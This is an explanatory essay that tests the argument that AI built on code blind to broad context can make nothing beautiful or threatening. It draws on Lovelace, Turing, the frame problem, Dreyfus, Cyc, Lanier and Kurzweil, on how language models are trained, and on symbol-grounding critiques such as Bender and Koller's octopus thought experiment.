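# Can an AI system built on code that ignores broad context produce anything beautiful or threatening?

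## What does the argument claim?

A computer program is a list of instructions that people write and a machine carries out, and programmers call those instructions code. Every artificial intelligence (AI) system runs on a computer, so there is code somewhere in all of them. A recurring argument draws a large conclusion from this. Code responds to the inputs its authors wrote it for, the argument runs, and is blind to the wider situation in which it operates. A machine made of such stuff can therefore produce nothing beautiful, and nobody has reason to fear it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier each pressed the point about context, but no author seems to have put the whole argument in quite these words. In reconstruction, it has four premises and a conclusion:

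1. AI systems are built on code.
2. Code ignores broad context.
3. A system ignores whatever its code ignores.
4. Making something beautiful and posing a threat both require a grasp of broad context.
5. So an AI system can make nothing beautiful and can pose no threat.

"Broad context" means anything relevant to a task that is not in the input. A program ignores a fact when none of its instructions depends on that fact. For example, an online form that expects the month before the day will reject 31/12 from a visitor in London, because none of its code depends on where visitors live or how people there write dates.

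The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the four premises has to accept the conclusion. Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. The fourth combines two claims, and one could be true without the other, since a machine might need to grasp context to write a good poem but not to black out a city. The third is easy to leave unstated, and it is the least secure of the four given how people make AI systems today.

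### Four kinds of context

Someone might type this message to an assistant on a phone: "Tell Mum dinner's off. She'll be at the station by now." To handle it well, the assistant needs context that the message leaves out. It needs background facts, such as that trains run on a timetable and that news of a cancellation is most useful before the guest boards. It also needs facts about the present situation, such as the time and whether her phone is on. It has to work out what the words refer to, since "off" could mean cancelled or gone bad, and "Mum" is one particular woman with one particular number. Finally, it needs to understand people's purposes and what is at stake for them. The sender wants to spare her a wasted journey, which matters much more if she is eighty and the last train home leaves at nine.

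A system can have some of these and lack others. An old-fashioned messaging program has the clock, her number and perhaps her location, but no background facts at all, and it would deliver "dinner's off" at three in the morning without a hitch. A language model with no link to the phone has the opposite gaps. It may well produce a reply that treats "off" as cancelled and the matter as urgent, yet nothing available to it settles what time it is. (Reference also raises a deeper question, whether the word "station" inside a machine is about stations at all. Philosophers discuss this under the name of grounding.)

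The argument is valid only if premises 2 and 4 use "context" in the same sense. If code ignores only the present situation, while beauty requires only a feel for people's purposes, the conclusion does not follow.

### Where a language model's knowledge comes from

Most of the current debate is about language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reduced the method for building one to 200 lines of Python code, which run in about a minute on a laptop.

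The script starts from a file of about 32,000 first names. It assigns a number to each letter and adds one marker for the start and end of a name, which makes 27 symbols, or tokens. (In a commercial model, a token is usually a word or a piece of one.) The script then fills a table with 4,192 random numbers, called weights, which determine what the model will output.

Training changes the weights. The script takes a name, say "emma", and at each position uses the weights to compute a probability for each of the 27 tokens that might come next. It then computes the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. For each weight, the script uses calculus to find how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then adjusts every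 weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next name.

With random weights, the loss is about 3.3, the same as for blind guessing among 27 tokens. After training on 1,000 names, it falls to about 2.37, roughly the loss for blind guessing among 11. The script then stops changing the weights and uses them to sample one letter at a time, which produces plausible names such as "vialan" and "karia".

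Among the patterns the model learns, Karpathy mentions that "q" and "u" tend to go together and that names rarely have three consonants in a row. Neither pattern appears in the script. As he puts it, "The parameters are the knowledge of the model", where "parameters" is another word for weights. If a file of city names or short poems replaces the first names, the model will learn to generate those instead, with no change to the rest of the code.

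Commercial models are trained by the same core procedure, according to Karpathy, but they have hundreds of billions of weights and learn from trillions of tokens, on thousands of specialised chips that run for months. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) also describes training that starts from random weights, when the model's predictions are no better than chance, and makes small corrections over billions of steps.

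After this stage, a model does little besides continue documents. Developers then shape its behavior with further training, starting with the same procedure on curated conversations. Next, in a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same request, and developers train a separate scoring model to predict those rankings. They use its scores to further adjust the language model's weights. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in service.

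The code does include one general way of using context, in the narrow sense of the text supplied. Older techniques gave each word a single fixed list of numbers, so "bank" had the same list in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Current models use a mechanism called attention, which lets the processing of each token draw on the tokens before it, and more heavily on some than on others. This allows a model to work out what "it" refers to in a sentence, or keep track of a character through a long document. The code computes scores for the earlier tokens, but the weights determine which ones score highly in which circumstances.

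A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time, is easy to confuse with broad context. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, has a window of up to one million tokens and a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. The model could not tell whether Mum has caught her train this evening from a million tokens of old family letters, or from weights whose training data stop in May. Somebody would have to type her whereabouts into the window, or a tool such as a map or a search engine would have to supply them.

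### The gap between code and system

The third premise now looks more doubtful, though it would hold for some machines. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined one, now known as Blockhead, for which a large team of researchers had written out in advance a good answer to every question a judge might ask. Blockhead would lack anything the team overlooked. A language model's programmers instead write a general procedure for adjusting numbers, and the information in the finished model's weights, which shapes its output, depends overwhelmingly on the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, draws the same contrast between learning from data and hand-written instructions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that the strategies a model acquires in training "arrive inscrutable to us", its developers.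 If a system's developers can't work out how it solves problems, it would be odd for their code to reveal its limits.

One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a model called talkie, with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The two did similarly on core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. When the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the overall gap shrank by about half. The difference is plainer in conversation. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers expressed doubt that there would be a second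 world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

Two problems complicate the comparison. Machine transcription garbled much of the old print, and Levine and colleagues found in separate tests that models trained on such transcriptions learn only about 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones, so some of talkie's deficit must come from bad transcription. Their filter also let some later material through, and talkie has some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. But both problems are faults in the data, so neither is a reason to attribute the difference to the code.

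Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar pattern using a standard modern architecture and a corpus that runs from 1700 to 1913. They measured how improbable descriptions of 2,344 historical events were under several models. Descriptions of events after the cutoff were markedly more improbable under the models trained on historical text, while the figure for a modern model stayed comparatively flat across the centuries. This supports the same conclusion as the talkie pair, but it is weaker evidence because the models differ in more than their training data.

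The difference in size between a model and its code supports a similar conclusion. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) lists the base model's file at 53.1 gigabytes, while Karpathy's 200 lines of code would fit on a few sheets of paper. The software that trains a large model is far longer, but most of the extra code makes the procedure faster and adds no information about steamships.

A defender of the argument might answer that the training text is itself an input, and one the code was written for. This is fair, but it makes premise 2 harder to defend. If a program was written for inputs that include trillions of words about trains, dinners and mothers, being confined to those inputs no longer cuts it off from background facts. The word "code" is ambiguous in a similar way. If it means only what people write, premise 2 is plausible and premise 3 needs support. If it also covers the weights,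 premise 3 is nearly trivial, but premise 2 becomes a claim about what training can and cannot put into weights, which nobody can check by reading a program.

A better reply for the defender is that predicting tokens may be the wrong kind of task, so that however much text a model is trained on, its weights encode patterns of words but not what the words are for. Karpathy himself writes that a language model "has no concept of truth" and works only with what is statistically plausible, and he leaves readers to decide whether to call that understanding. This reply may be right, but it is a different argument from the one about code, and it needs evidence about trained models.

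Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system cannot have some capacity because its workings can be described in humbler terms, such as mere statistics or mere next-token prediction. They compare this to denying that a piano can produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. The humble description may be accurate, but it rules out the capacity only if someone also shows that a system fitting that description could not have it. The argument that an AI system is "only code" has the same form and needs the same further support.

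Hand-written code still surrounds the finished model. Developers connect models to web browsers, memory and other tools, and add filters that block some requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of a single model with different safeguards. A flaw in one of these outer layers might fit premise 2 very well, but it would be little evidence about the weights.

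### What counts as beautiful or threatening

Some definitions of "beautiful" and "threatening" would settle the question in advance. If beauty requires a maker who felt something, and a threat requires an intention to harm, then a machine without feelings or intentions can produce neither, whether or not its code ignores context. Wider definitions leave the question open.

In this report, a thing is beautiful if informed judges value it for how it looks, reads or works. Counting how a thing works means that proofs, chess games, engineering and code can be beautiful, as well as poems and pictures. Karpathy, for example, says of his 200 lines of code, "I think it is beautiful". The definition leaves out the maker's state of mind, so anyone who thinks it matters to a work's beauty must argue for that.

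A system is threatening if it can cause serious harm, intended or not, so a flood is a threat in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of labour markets. All three count when the harm is serious. In malicious use, a person may supply the purposes and much of the understanding of the situation, so it is far from obvious that premise 4 holds in such cases.

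### Why text-only models matter

Many arguments about context concern whether a machine that has only processed writing could learn what writing leaves out. The leading models of 2026 are poor test cases for that question because developers also train them on pictures, sometimes on audio, and through reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which the model makes attempts and the successful ones shift its weights. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists tests on images, operating a computer and searching the web. If such a model correctly answers a question about the layout of a room, it might be relying partly on what it learned from photographs of rooms.

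Evidence about what text alone can teach therefore has to come from models trained only on text, which are often older or smaller, or built for research, as talkie was. If such a model fails a test of spatial sense, the failure shows a limit of that model, or at most a limit of learning from text, and a newer system also trained on images may not share it.

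## Why did critics think programs could not deal with context?

In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began to design the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards, but he never finished it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the engine and added *Notes by the Translator*, in which she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

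Her remark implies that a program takes account of a circumstance only if somebody foresaw it and knew how to write an instruction for it. That is close to premise 2, the claim that code ignores broad context. But Lovelace did not make the rest of the argument. Although she denied that the engine could be original, she suggested in the same notes that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could work on.

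Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called her remark "Lady Lovelace's Objection" and answered several versions of it. Some people took it to mean that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work did not simply grow out of what they had been taught. Others took it to mean that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he rarely calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that a mind that knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every instruction in a program and still have little idea of its results.

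This answers Lovelace well but premise 2 only partly, because a program can surprise its author and still fail to take its situation into account. The online form that rejects a London visitor's date, for example, might surprise its author.

Another objection in Turing's paper, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour, is more relevant. It starts from the claim that nobody could write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault might light both at once. Stopping seems safest, though it may cause some further difficulty that no rule covers either. Turing accepted that such rules would never be complete, but denied that this separates people from machines. He thought the objection rested on confusing rules of conduct, which are instructions someone can follow, such as "stop at red",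 with laws of behaviour, which are regularities that hold of a body whether or not its owner knows them. People may be subject to a complete set of laws of behaviour without having a complete set of rules of conduct, and the same could be true of a machine.

Turing also suggested that instead of programming an adult mind, researchers could program something like a child's and then teach it. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the pupil, which is roughly the position of language model developers today. For most of the next forty years, though, the best-known work in AI tried to program the adult mind directly.

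### The frame problem

The other way was to write knowledge as statements in formal logic and have a program deduce what to do from them. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this, which they called the frame problem, in their 1969 paper *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*.

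Suppose a household robot can perform 10 actions, and its program keeps track of 50 facts, such as whether the cup is on the table, whether the lamp is on and whether the back door is locked. The programmer writes a statement that after the robot moves the cup to the shelf, the cup is on the shelf. Any person would assume the lamp is still on, but that doesn't follow from the statement, which is only about the cup and is consistent with a world in which lamps go out whenever cups move. So the programmer has to add a statement that if the lamp was on before the robot moved the cup, it is on afterwards, and another that if the back door was locked, it is still locked.

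A naive logic may need a separate statement for every pair of an action and a fact that the action leaves unchanged. With 10 actions and 50 facts, there are 10 × 50 = 500 pairs. If each action changes two facts, 20 of the pairs involve a change, and the other 480 each need a statement that nothing changes. A robot with 1,000 actions and 10,000 facts could need nearly 10 million such statements.

The obvious remedy, assuming that every fact persists unless something changes it, proved awkward to make precise. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published a small example in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. Fred should die, but a logic that only minimizes unexplained changes also allows a story in which the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each story contains one departure from persistence, Fred's death in the first and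 the unloading in the second, so the logic gives no basis for choosing between them.

Raymond Reiter, building on work by several others, gave a neat solution in 1991 for a large class of cases. He wrote one statement for each fact, of this form:

*The fact holds after an action if and only if the action makes it hold, or it held before and the action does not make it stop holding.*

The statement for the lamp lists only switching on and switching off, so the program can deduce that the lamp stays on when the cup moves. Fifty statements now replace 500, and their total length depends mostly on how many effects the actions have. The frame problem therefore has respectable solutions as a technical problem in logic, but they require the programmer to list everything that could affect the lamp. If nobody thought of power cuts, the program will deduce that the lamp stays on during one.

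Philosophers applied the name "frame problem" to the much wider problem of how a thinker decides what is worth considering at all. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in a 1984 essay, *Cognitive Wheels*, with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. The designers build a second robot that checks the implications of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They then build a third that ignores irrelevant implications, but the bomb goes off while it sits outside the door listing thousands of things to ignore.

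With Reiter's method, these robots would need far fewer statements about walls, but they would still have no way to work out from it that the bomb is relevant and the walls are not. This wider problem of deciding what is relevant is the one that matters for premise 2.

### Dreyfus on skill and involvement

Hubert Dreyfus thought that no set of rules could enable a program to work out which facts are relevant. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that such rules lead to a regress. Facts are relevant only relative to what somebody is doing. A programmer could write a rule about which facts matter in a given type of situation, for example that the time matters when someone is on the way to dinner. But to use the rule, the program must recognise that it is in a situation of that type, which again requires picking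 out the features that matter. A further rule for picking out those features would raise the same difficulty.

Dreyfus argued that people escape the regress because they never start from bare facts. Their bodies, needs and current activities make some features of the world stand out before they deliberate. Someone who has just burned the dinner sees that Mum's train is relevant without searching a list of facts.

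He supported this with an account of skill that he and his brother Stuart gave in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They argued that beginners follow explicit rules, such as a learner driver's rule to change gear at a certain speed, while experts respond to whole situations and often can't state any rule that fits what they do. The brothers tested this informally on Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess. Kaplan had to add up numbers that he heard at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He more than held his own. The test involved only one player. It suggests that an expert can play well while his capacity for deliberate analysis is occupied, but it can't show what his brain was doing.

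Turing distinguished rules that people follow from laws that describe their behavior, so experts may follow no rules they can state and still obey laws that a machine could copy. Dreyfus accepted that brains obey physical laws, but he denied that those laws amount to rules for handling facts, the kind of rules AI researchers of his day were trying to write. His regress argument therefore applies to programs that pick out relevant facts by explicit rules, and it leaves open whether another kind of machine could do better.

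Hubert Dreyfus had argued that chess programs would not get far by counting out moves without a human player's sense of which parts of the board matter. In 1967 he lost a game to MacHack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. A defender can say, rightly it seems, that this result tells us little about common sense because everything relevant to a chess game is on the board. But it does show that people's way of doing a task need not be the only way, so it is risky to infer what any machine must have from how humans handle relevance.

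### Cyc and the attempt to write common sense down

One way to prove Dreyfus wrong about common sense would be to write it down. Douglas Lenat started a project in Texas in 1984, called Cyc, to do this. His staff entered everyday knowledge by hand in a formal language: that people sleep at night, that nobody can be in two places at once, that a glass of milk should be carried upright. Lenat hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest on its own by reading.

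To handle context, the project's designers divided its knowledge into "microtheories", each a set of statements that hold under shared assumptions. In a microtheory about the real world, there are no vampires, while in one about Bram Stoker's novel, Dracula is a vampire. The two do not clash because the program reasons within one or the other. This works when someone has already labelled the context, but deciding which microtheory fits a new situation raises the problem of relevance again.

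In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it had taken more than 1,000 person-years, and its knowledge base held about 24.5 million rules and other assertions. A story in the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, helps show why the work took so long. Cyc was given an account of a man named Fred shaving in the morning. Its knowledge base said that people have no electrical parts, but it inferred that Fred had some because he was holding an electric razor, so it asked whether he was still a person while he shaved. Adding one more statement would fix the error, but only after someone had found it.

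Cyc found customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help researchers query medical databases, but it never became able to acquire the rest of common sense by reading. Dreyfus would have predicted roughly this outcome. We would also expect it if a machine could hold the knowledge but there was far too much to type in, so Cyc's disappointing record supports his claim about rules better than his claim about bodies and needs.

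### Lanier and the Windows crash

Dreyfus was mostly concerned with whether machines could be intelligent. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) further concluded that they would not take over. Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had spent two decades among people who expected computers to start designing their own successors, perhaps around 2020, and then displace humanity. He thought these people had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones.

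The expectation rested largely on Moore's Law, by which a given sum of money buys about twice as much computation every year and a half or so. Lanier accepted the trend for hardware but denied that software was keeping up. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new one was far faster in every respect but had to run all night. He offered several explanations. Doubling the size of a problem often much more than doubles the work of solving it. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read it. And large programs contain old pieces written in different contexts, with small incompatibilities wherever the pieces meet.

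He attributed much of this to a property he called brittleness, meaning that software "breaks before it bends". A wooden shelf gives some warning by sagging under too many books, but a program with one misplaced character may not run at all. He joked that just as superintelligent robots were about to consume humanity, "our dear old species will likely be saved by a Windows crash", leaving the robots begging us to reboot them.

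The joke rested on the serious claim that a takeover could begin only if someone wrote software able to improve itself, and people had shown no sign of being able to do that. Lanier considered the reply that a neural network running on an old operating system might grow large enough to have an insight and rewrite the system beneath it. He doubted this because, in every case he knew of, a layer of a system that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, adapt to a new drug within a few years but would take an extremely long time to evolve into owls. He concluded that the faults that drive computer users mad are "the best insurance our species has for long term survival".

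The essay is more careful than this conclusion suggests. Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy because of human error or by its nature, and he claimed only "some metaphorical support" for the second possibility. If the cause is human error, the protection that unwieldy software provides could end. He thought even crude software could do harm. He pointed out that Americans take out loans they don't need in order to raise the credit ratings that simple programs compute. Those programs ignore nearly everything about a borrower's life, yet people rearrange their lives around them. He also feared that a few very rich people would use technology to become almost a separate species.

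Short versions of the argument leave out much of this. The headline material of Cave's newspaper article *Artificial Stupidity* presents Lanier as holding that computers are "too dumb to take over the world", and the argument still circulates in close to that form. It is flawed as a general reason to feel safe, because brittle software can do harm by breaking, and a Windows crash that might stop a robot army is just as likely to stop an ambulance service. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

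### Dyson and Kurzweil reply

The historian of technology George Dyson agreed that code was bad but thought this helped machines advance. McCarty (2000) quotes most of his answer in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*. Dyson starts from a 1956 paper in which the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to get reliable results from unreliable components. Dyson writes that it makes no difference whether reliable code runs on bad hardware or bad code runs on reliable hardware. He argues that it is "lousy code that is bringing the digital universe to life", because crashes and ambiguities push engineers towards methods that tolerate faults, as living cells do.

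Dyson's example of such a method is "template-based addressing". An ordinary program fetches data from a numbered location, and if one digit of the number is wrong, it fetches the wrong data. A molecule in a cell finds its partner by fit, wherever the partner is, and a near fit is often enough. Dyson gives no evidence that crashing Windows would lead to anything like this, and it doesn't seem to have. But he picked the right property, because the attention mechanism in language models selects earlier tokens by how well they match a query computed from the current token, which is much more like finding by fit than fetching by number. Engineers designed this mechanism deliberately; it did not emerge from a "primordial soup" of old subroutines.

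McCarty also quotes Dennett, who noticed a tension in Lanier's essay between the idea that people who dream of superintelligent machines are hopelessly wrong and the idea that we should refuse to follow them because they might succeed. Dennett suggested that the best reading combines the two, so that they will fail to build what they dream of but will build something else that is evil in the attempt. Someone who takes that view can agree that software is stupid and still be frightened of what these people will make.

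Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked for decades on pattern recognition and was one of the people Lanier was attacking, gave a longer and more technical answer in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). He denied that complex software has to be brittle, citing programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care. He also denied that software had stopped improving. In 1985, a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 and needed three hours of training, while by 2001 one with 100,000 words cost $50 and needed five minutes.

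These examples somewhat weaken the claim that software never improves, but they do less to weaken the claim about context, because landing an aircraft is a narrow task and engineers spend years working out what could go wrong. Kurzweil made a stronger argument when he discussed neural networks and other methods that he called self-organising. He argued that they can increase a system's complexity "without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logical systems", and that designers often cannot fully predict their behaviour. He said he did not expect anyone to program intelligence link by link, as in "some huge CYC-like expert system".

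He backed this with an estimate from biology. He estimated that the human genome contains about 23 million bytes of useful information after repetitions are removed, which is less than Microsoft Word. Describing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about a million times as much information as the genome holds. The genome must therefore specify a process that begins with a good deal of randomness and organises itself as the person interacts with the world, rather than a wiring diagram. The figures are rough, but the point applies well to language models, in which a short training procedure similarly produces an enormous file of weights.

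Kurzweil was less accurate about how this would happen. His "specific game plan" was to scan the brain, model its several hundred regions and copy their methods, and he expected the software to be ready by around 2030. Developers built language models without mapping the brain this way, taking the general idea of a network from neuroscience but very little of the detail.

### Protocols and patterns

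Two years later, Lanier (2003) offered his own explanation for brittleness, which brought him surprisingly close to Kurzweil. In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality of Cats and Apples*, he traced the problem to the founders of computer science, who had modelled information on signals passing down a wire. Only one signal arrives at a time, so its meaning depends on when it arrives, and sender and receiver must agree in advance on a scheme, which Lanier called a protocol. If either side departs from it slightly, communication may fail altogether. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, had made a related complaint that the standard design of computers had led AI researchers towards models of thought quite unlike biological intelligence.

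An eye, by contrast, takes in many points of light at once through the retina. Lanier recommended building software that works more like this, using what he called pattern classification, in which a bit gets its meaning partly from other bits measured at the same moment. Such a system is meant to be "an ever better guesser instead of a perfect decoder". It constantly makes small errors but keeps working. It may also predict what is about to happen and use its mistakes to improve.

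His best example was a program that tracked faces. It broke a camera image into a list of local features, such as the corner of an eye, and compared that list with its lists for known faces. He hoped the program would also predict how the head would move next, then use its errors to tune itself. For large software, he imagined modules that would recognise one another in the same tolerant way, through interfaces that a person could also use.

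The 2003 essay cites living things as proof that approximate systems can become very reliable, but living things share some of software's problems. In 2000 Lanier himself had suggested that "nature also has a software crisis", since evolution has never found a way to be anything but slow. Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), by the programmer Eric Raymond, responds to Lanier's claim in a later essay that small changes in genes produce small changes in bodies. Raymond points out that a single mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects; the best-known mutants have legs where their antennae should be. Biology is evidently brittle in places too, but this doesn't refute the engineering claim that guessing from patterns produces different and often more tolerable errors than following a protocol.

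### Which complaints apply to learned systems

Today's neural networks share much with what Lanier asked for in 2003. They take in many numbers at once, interpret each in light of others, and improve by correcting wrong predictions. He also had the idea of modules that use interfaces made for people, and developers now train models to operate ordinary software from pictures of the screen. These similarities raise the question of which of the critics' complaints were about computers in general and which were about hand-written rules.

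The complaint that programs break before they bend applies mainly to those built from written rules. A program that accepts only exact commands will reject the dinner message if it is misspelled as "tel mum diners off", but a language model will most likely respond as though the spelling were correct. Lanier observed that programs work well when they are small and become more brittle as they grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its number of weights rises, by about 16% for each tenfold increase, as long as data and computation also increase enough. Lower loss is not the same as reliability, but this trend is the opposite of the one Lanier described.

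His doubt about fast-changing layers has also held up poorly. Much of the world's AI runs on Linux, the operating system he picked for his example, and no network had to rewrite it. The weights changed a great deal while the layers beneath them stayed much the same. He missed, or at least underrated, the fact that an old and clumsy operating system can support a new kind of program without containing any insights itself.

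Learned systems are also brittle, but in a different way. In 2014, Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google showed that a network that correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, with 58% confidence, labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to see. The program returned a confident wrong answer instead of crashing, so a user who couldn't check the picture would have had no warning.

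A medical case shows more clearly what can go wrong with context. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the others. The networks could tell almost perfectly which system an image came from, which is a useful clue to the diagnosis in that data but worthless in a new hospital. In three of five comparisons, they did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. The networks did pick up information beyond the lungs without being programmed to look for it, but it was the wrong information to rely on.

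Both examples involve image classifiers that are now old and small, and how well current language models use unstated facts has to be tested. But the examples are evidence against the idea that learning removes the problem of relevance. A learning system relies on whatever predicted well in its training data, instead of a programmer's decision about what matters. Often this works better than anything a programmer could have written, but sometimes the system relies on something irrelevant, such as the style of a particular hospital's images.

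One of Lanier's complaints has, if anything, grown stronger. In 2000 he complained that AI was turning from a science into a craft, whose practitioners hoped software would evolve to do useful things and no longer cared how it worked. Developers of language models do care how their models work, and some study little else, but they admit that much of what happens in the weights is unclear to them. With hand-written rules, an engineer could at least find the line of code that made the program treat Fred's razor as part of Fred.

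In the introduction to the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus granted that neural networks avoid the regress, because nobody has to give them rules for relevance. He now objected that examples can be generalised in countless ways, and that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared enough of their needs, desires and bodily experience. The X-ray study fits this objection fairly well. However, the objection does not depend on code, and it does not rule out that people's writing reflects their needs and experience enough for a network to learn human standards of relevance from text. Dreyfus had less reason to consider that possibility in 1992.

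## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Some argue that no network could learn what matters to people from their writing, because a learner that has only words can never find out what the words are about. If they are right, premise 2 can be defended without appealing to code.

### The Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the argument its best-known form in a 1990 paper, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that looking up one unfamiliar string of characters leads only to more of them. An adult who speaks English might manage it by drawing on a first language and on knowledge of what people tend to write about, as codebreakers have done to decipher ancient scripts. But a learner with no first language, Harnad argued, would pass from one meaningless string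 to the next without ever connecting any of them to a real thing, such as a horse or a tree.

The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols in a system could mean something in themselves, rather than only to the people who read them. When a ticket machine prints the word "station", travellers know what it refers to, but the machine would run the same way if it printed a different word. Harnad argued that a system must connect some of its symbols to its senses. If it can recognise horses and stripes when it sees them, it can learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" without having seen one.

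Harnad thought only some words need to be learned through direct contact with the world. In 2016, Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and several colleagues estimated how many. They treated dictionaries as networks, with a link from each word to the words it helps define, and found that about 1% of the words would be enough to define all the rest. A child can learn that 1% by looking and touching. A text-only model has learned no words that way, so on Harnad's account it can't get the meanings of the rest from definitions.

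*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Harnad criticised only programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as Cyc did, and argues that language models face a similar problem. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. The vectors are therefore less arbitrary than the symbols in a rule-based program, but they still come entirely from text.

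### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the case against language models in a paper called *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want a window closed. A listener works this out from the conventional meaning of the words, the situation and some guesses about the speaker.

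In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It cannot see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

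A notices nothing wrong while she is only making small talk. Then she sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can't build the catapult or work out what might go wrong, though it may get by with vague praise. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she urgently asks how to defend herself with a few sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't send anything useful. Bender and Koller thought that A, if she survived, would discover the deception at this point.

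They concluded that a system trained only on form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning, whatever its design and however much text it is given. This conclusion does not cover a system whose data connect words to something else, such as photographs with matching captions. Bender and Koller did not dispute that a model can pick up traces of meaning from form, such as which words resemble each other, but they argued that these traces do not amount to meaning. In their view, reconstructing people's intentions "from the forms alone is hopeless", so they predicted that a model's use of language must eventually diverge from that of a person who has such intentions.

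The prediction looks weaker now than it did in 2020. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. The octopus could learn only from two castaways' messages, whereas a language model's training text includes camping guides, hunters' memoirs and debates about whether to run from a grizzly. Bender and Koller's defenders can reply that today's leading chatbots also learn from pictures and human feedback, so the claim doesn't cover them, and that A's next emergency may be one that nobody has written about. Both points are fair, but the second makes the prediction depend on how much of life people have written about, which a thought experiment can't measure.

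The claim about meaning can hold even if the octopus makes no mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that A may never notice the switch, and many readers will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing to it. Premise 2, however, is about ignoring context, and ignoring a fact means behaving the same way whether or not it is true. If the octopus sent suitable advice for a black bear and different, equally suitable advice for a grizzly, it would not be ignoring the difference between them, even if the words meant nothing to it.

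### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller also described a version with computer programs. A model is trained on all the well-formed Java programs published on one large website, but not on the results of running them. It then has to predict what a program will output. They argued that it could not, because a program's text does not specify what its instructions do.

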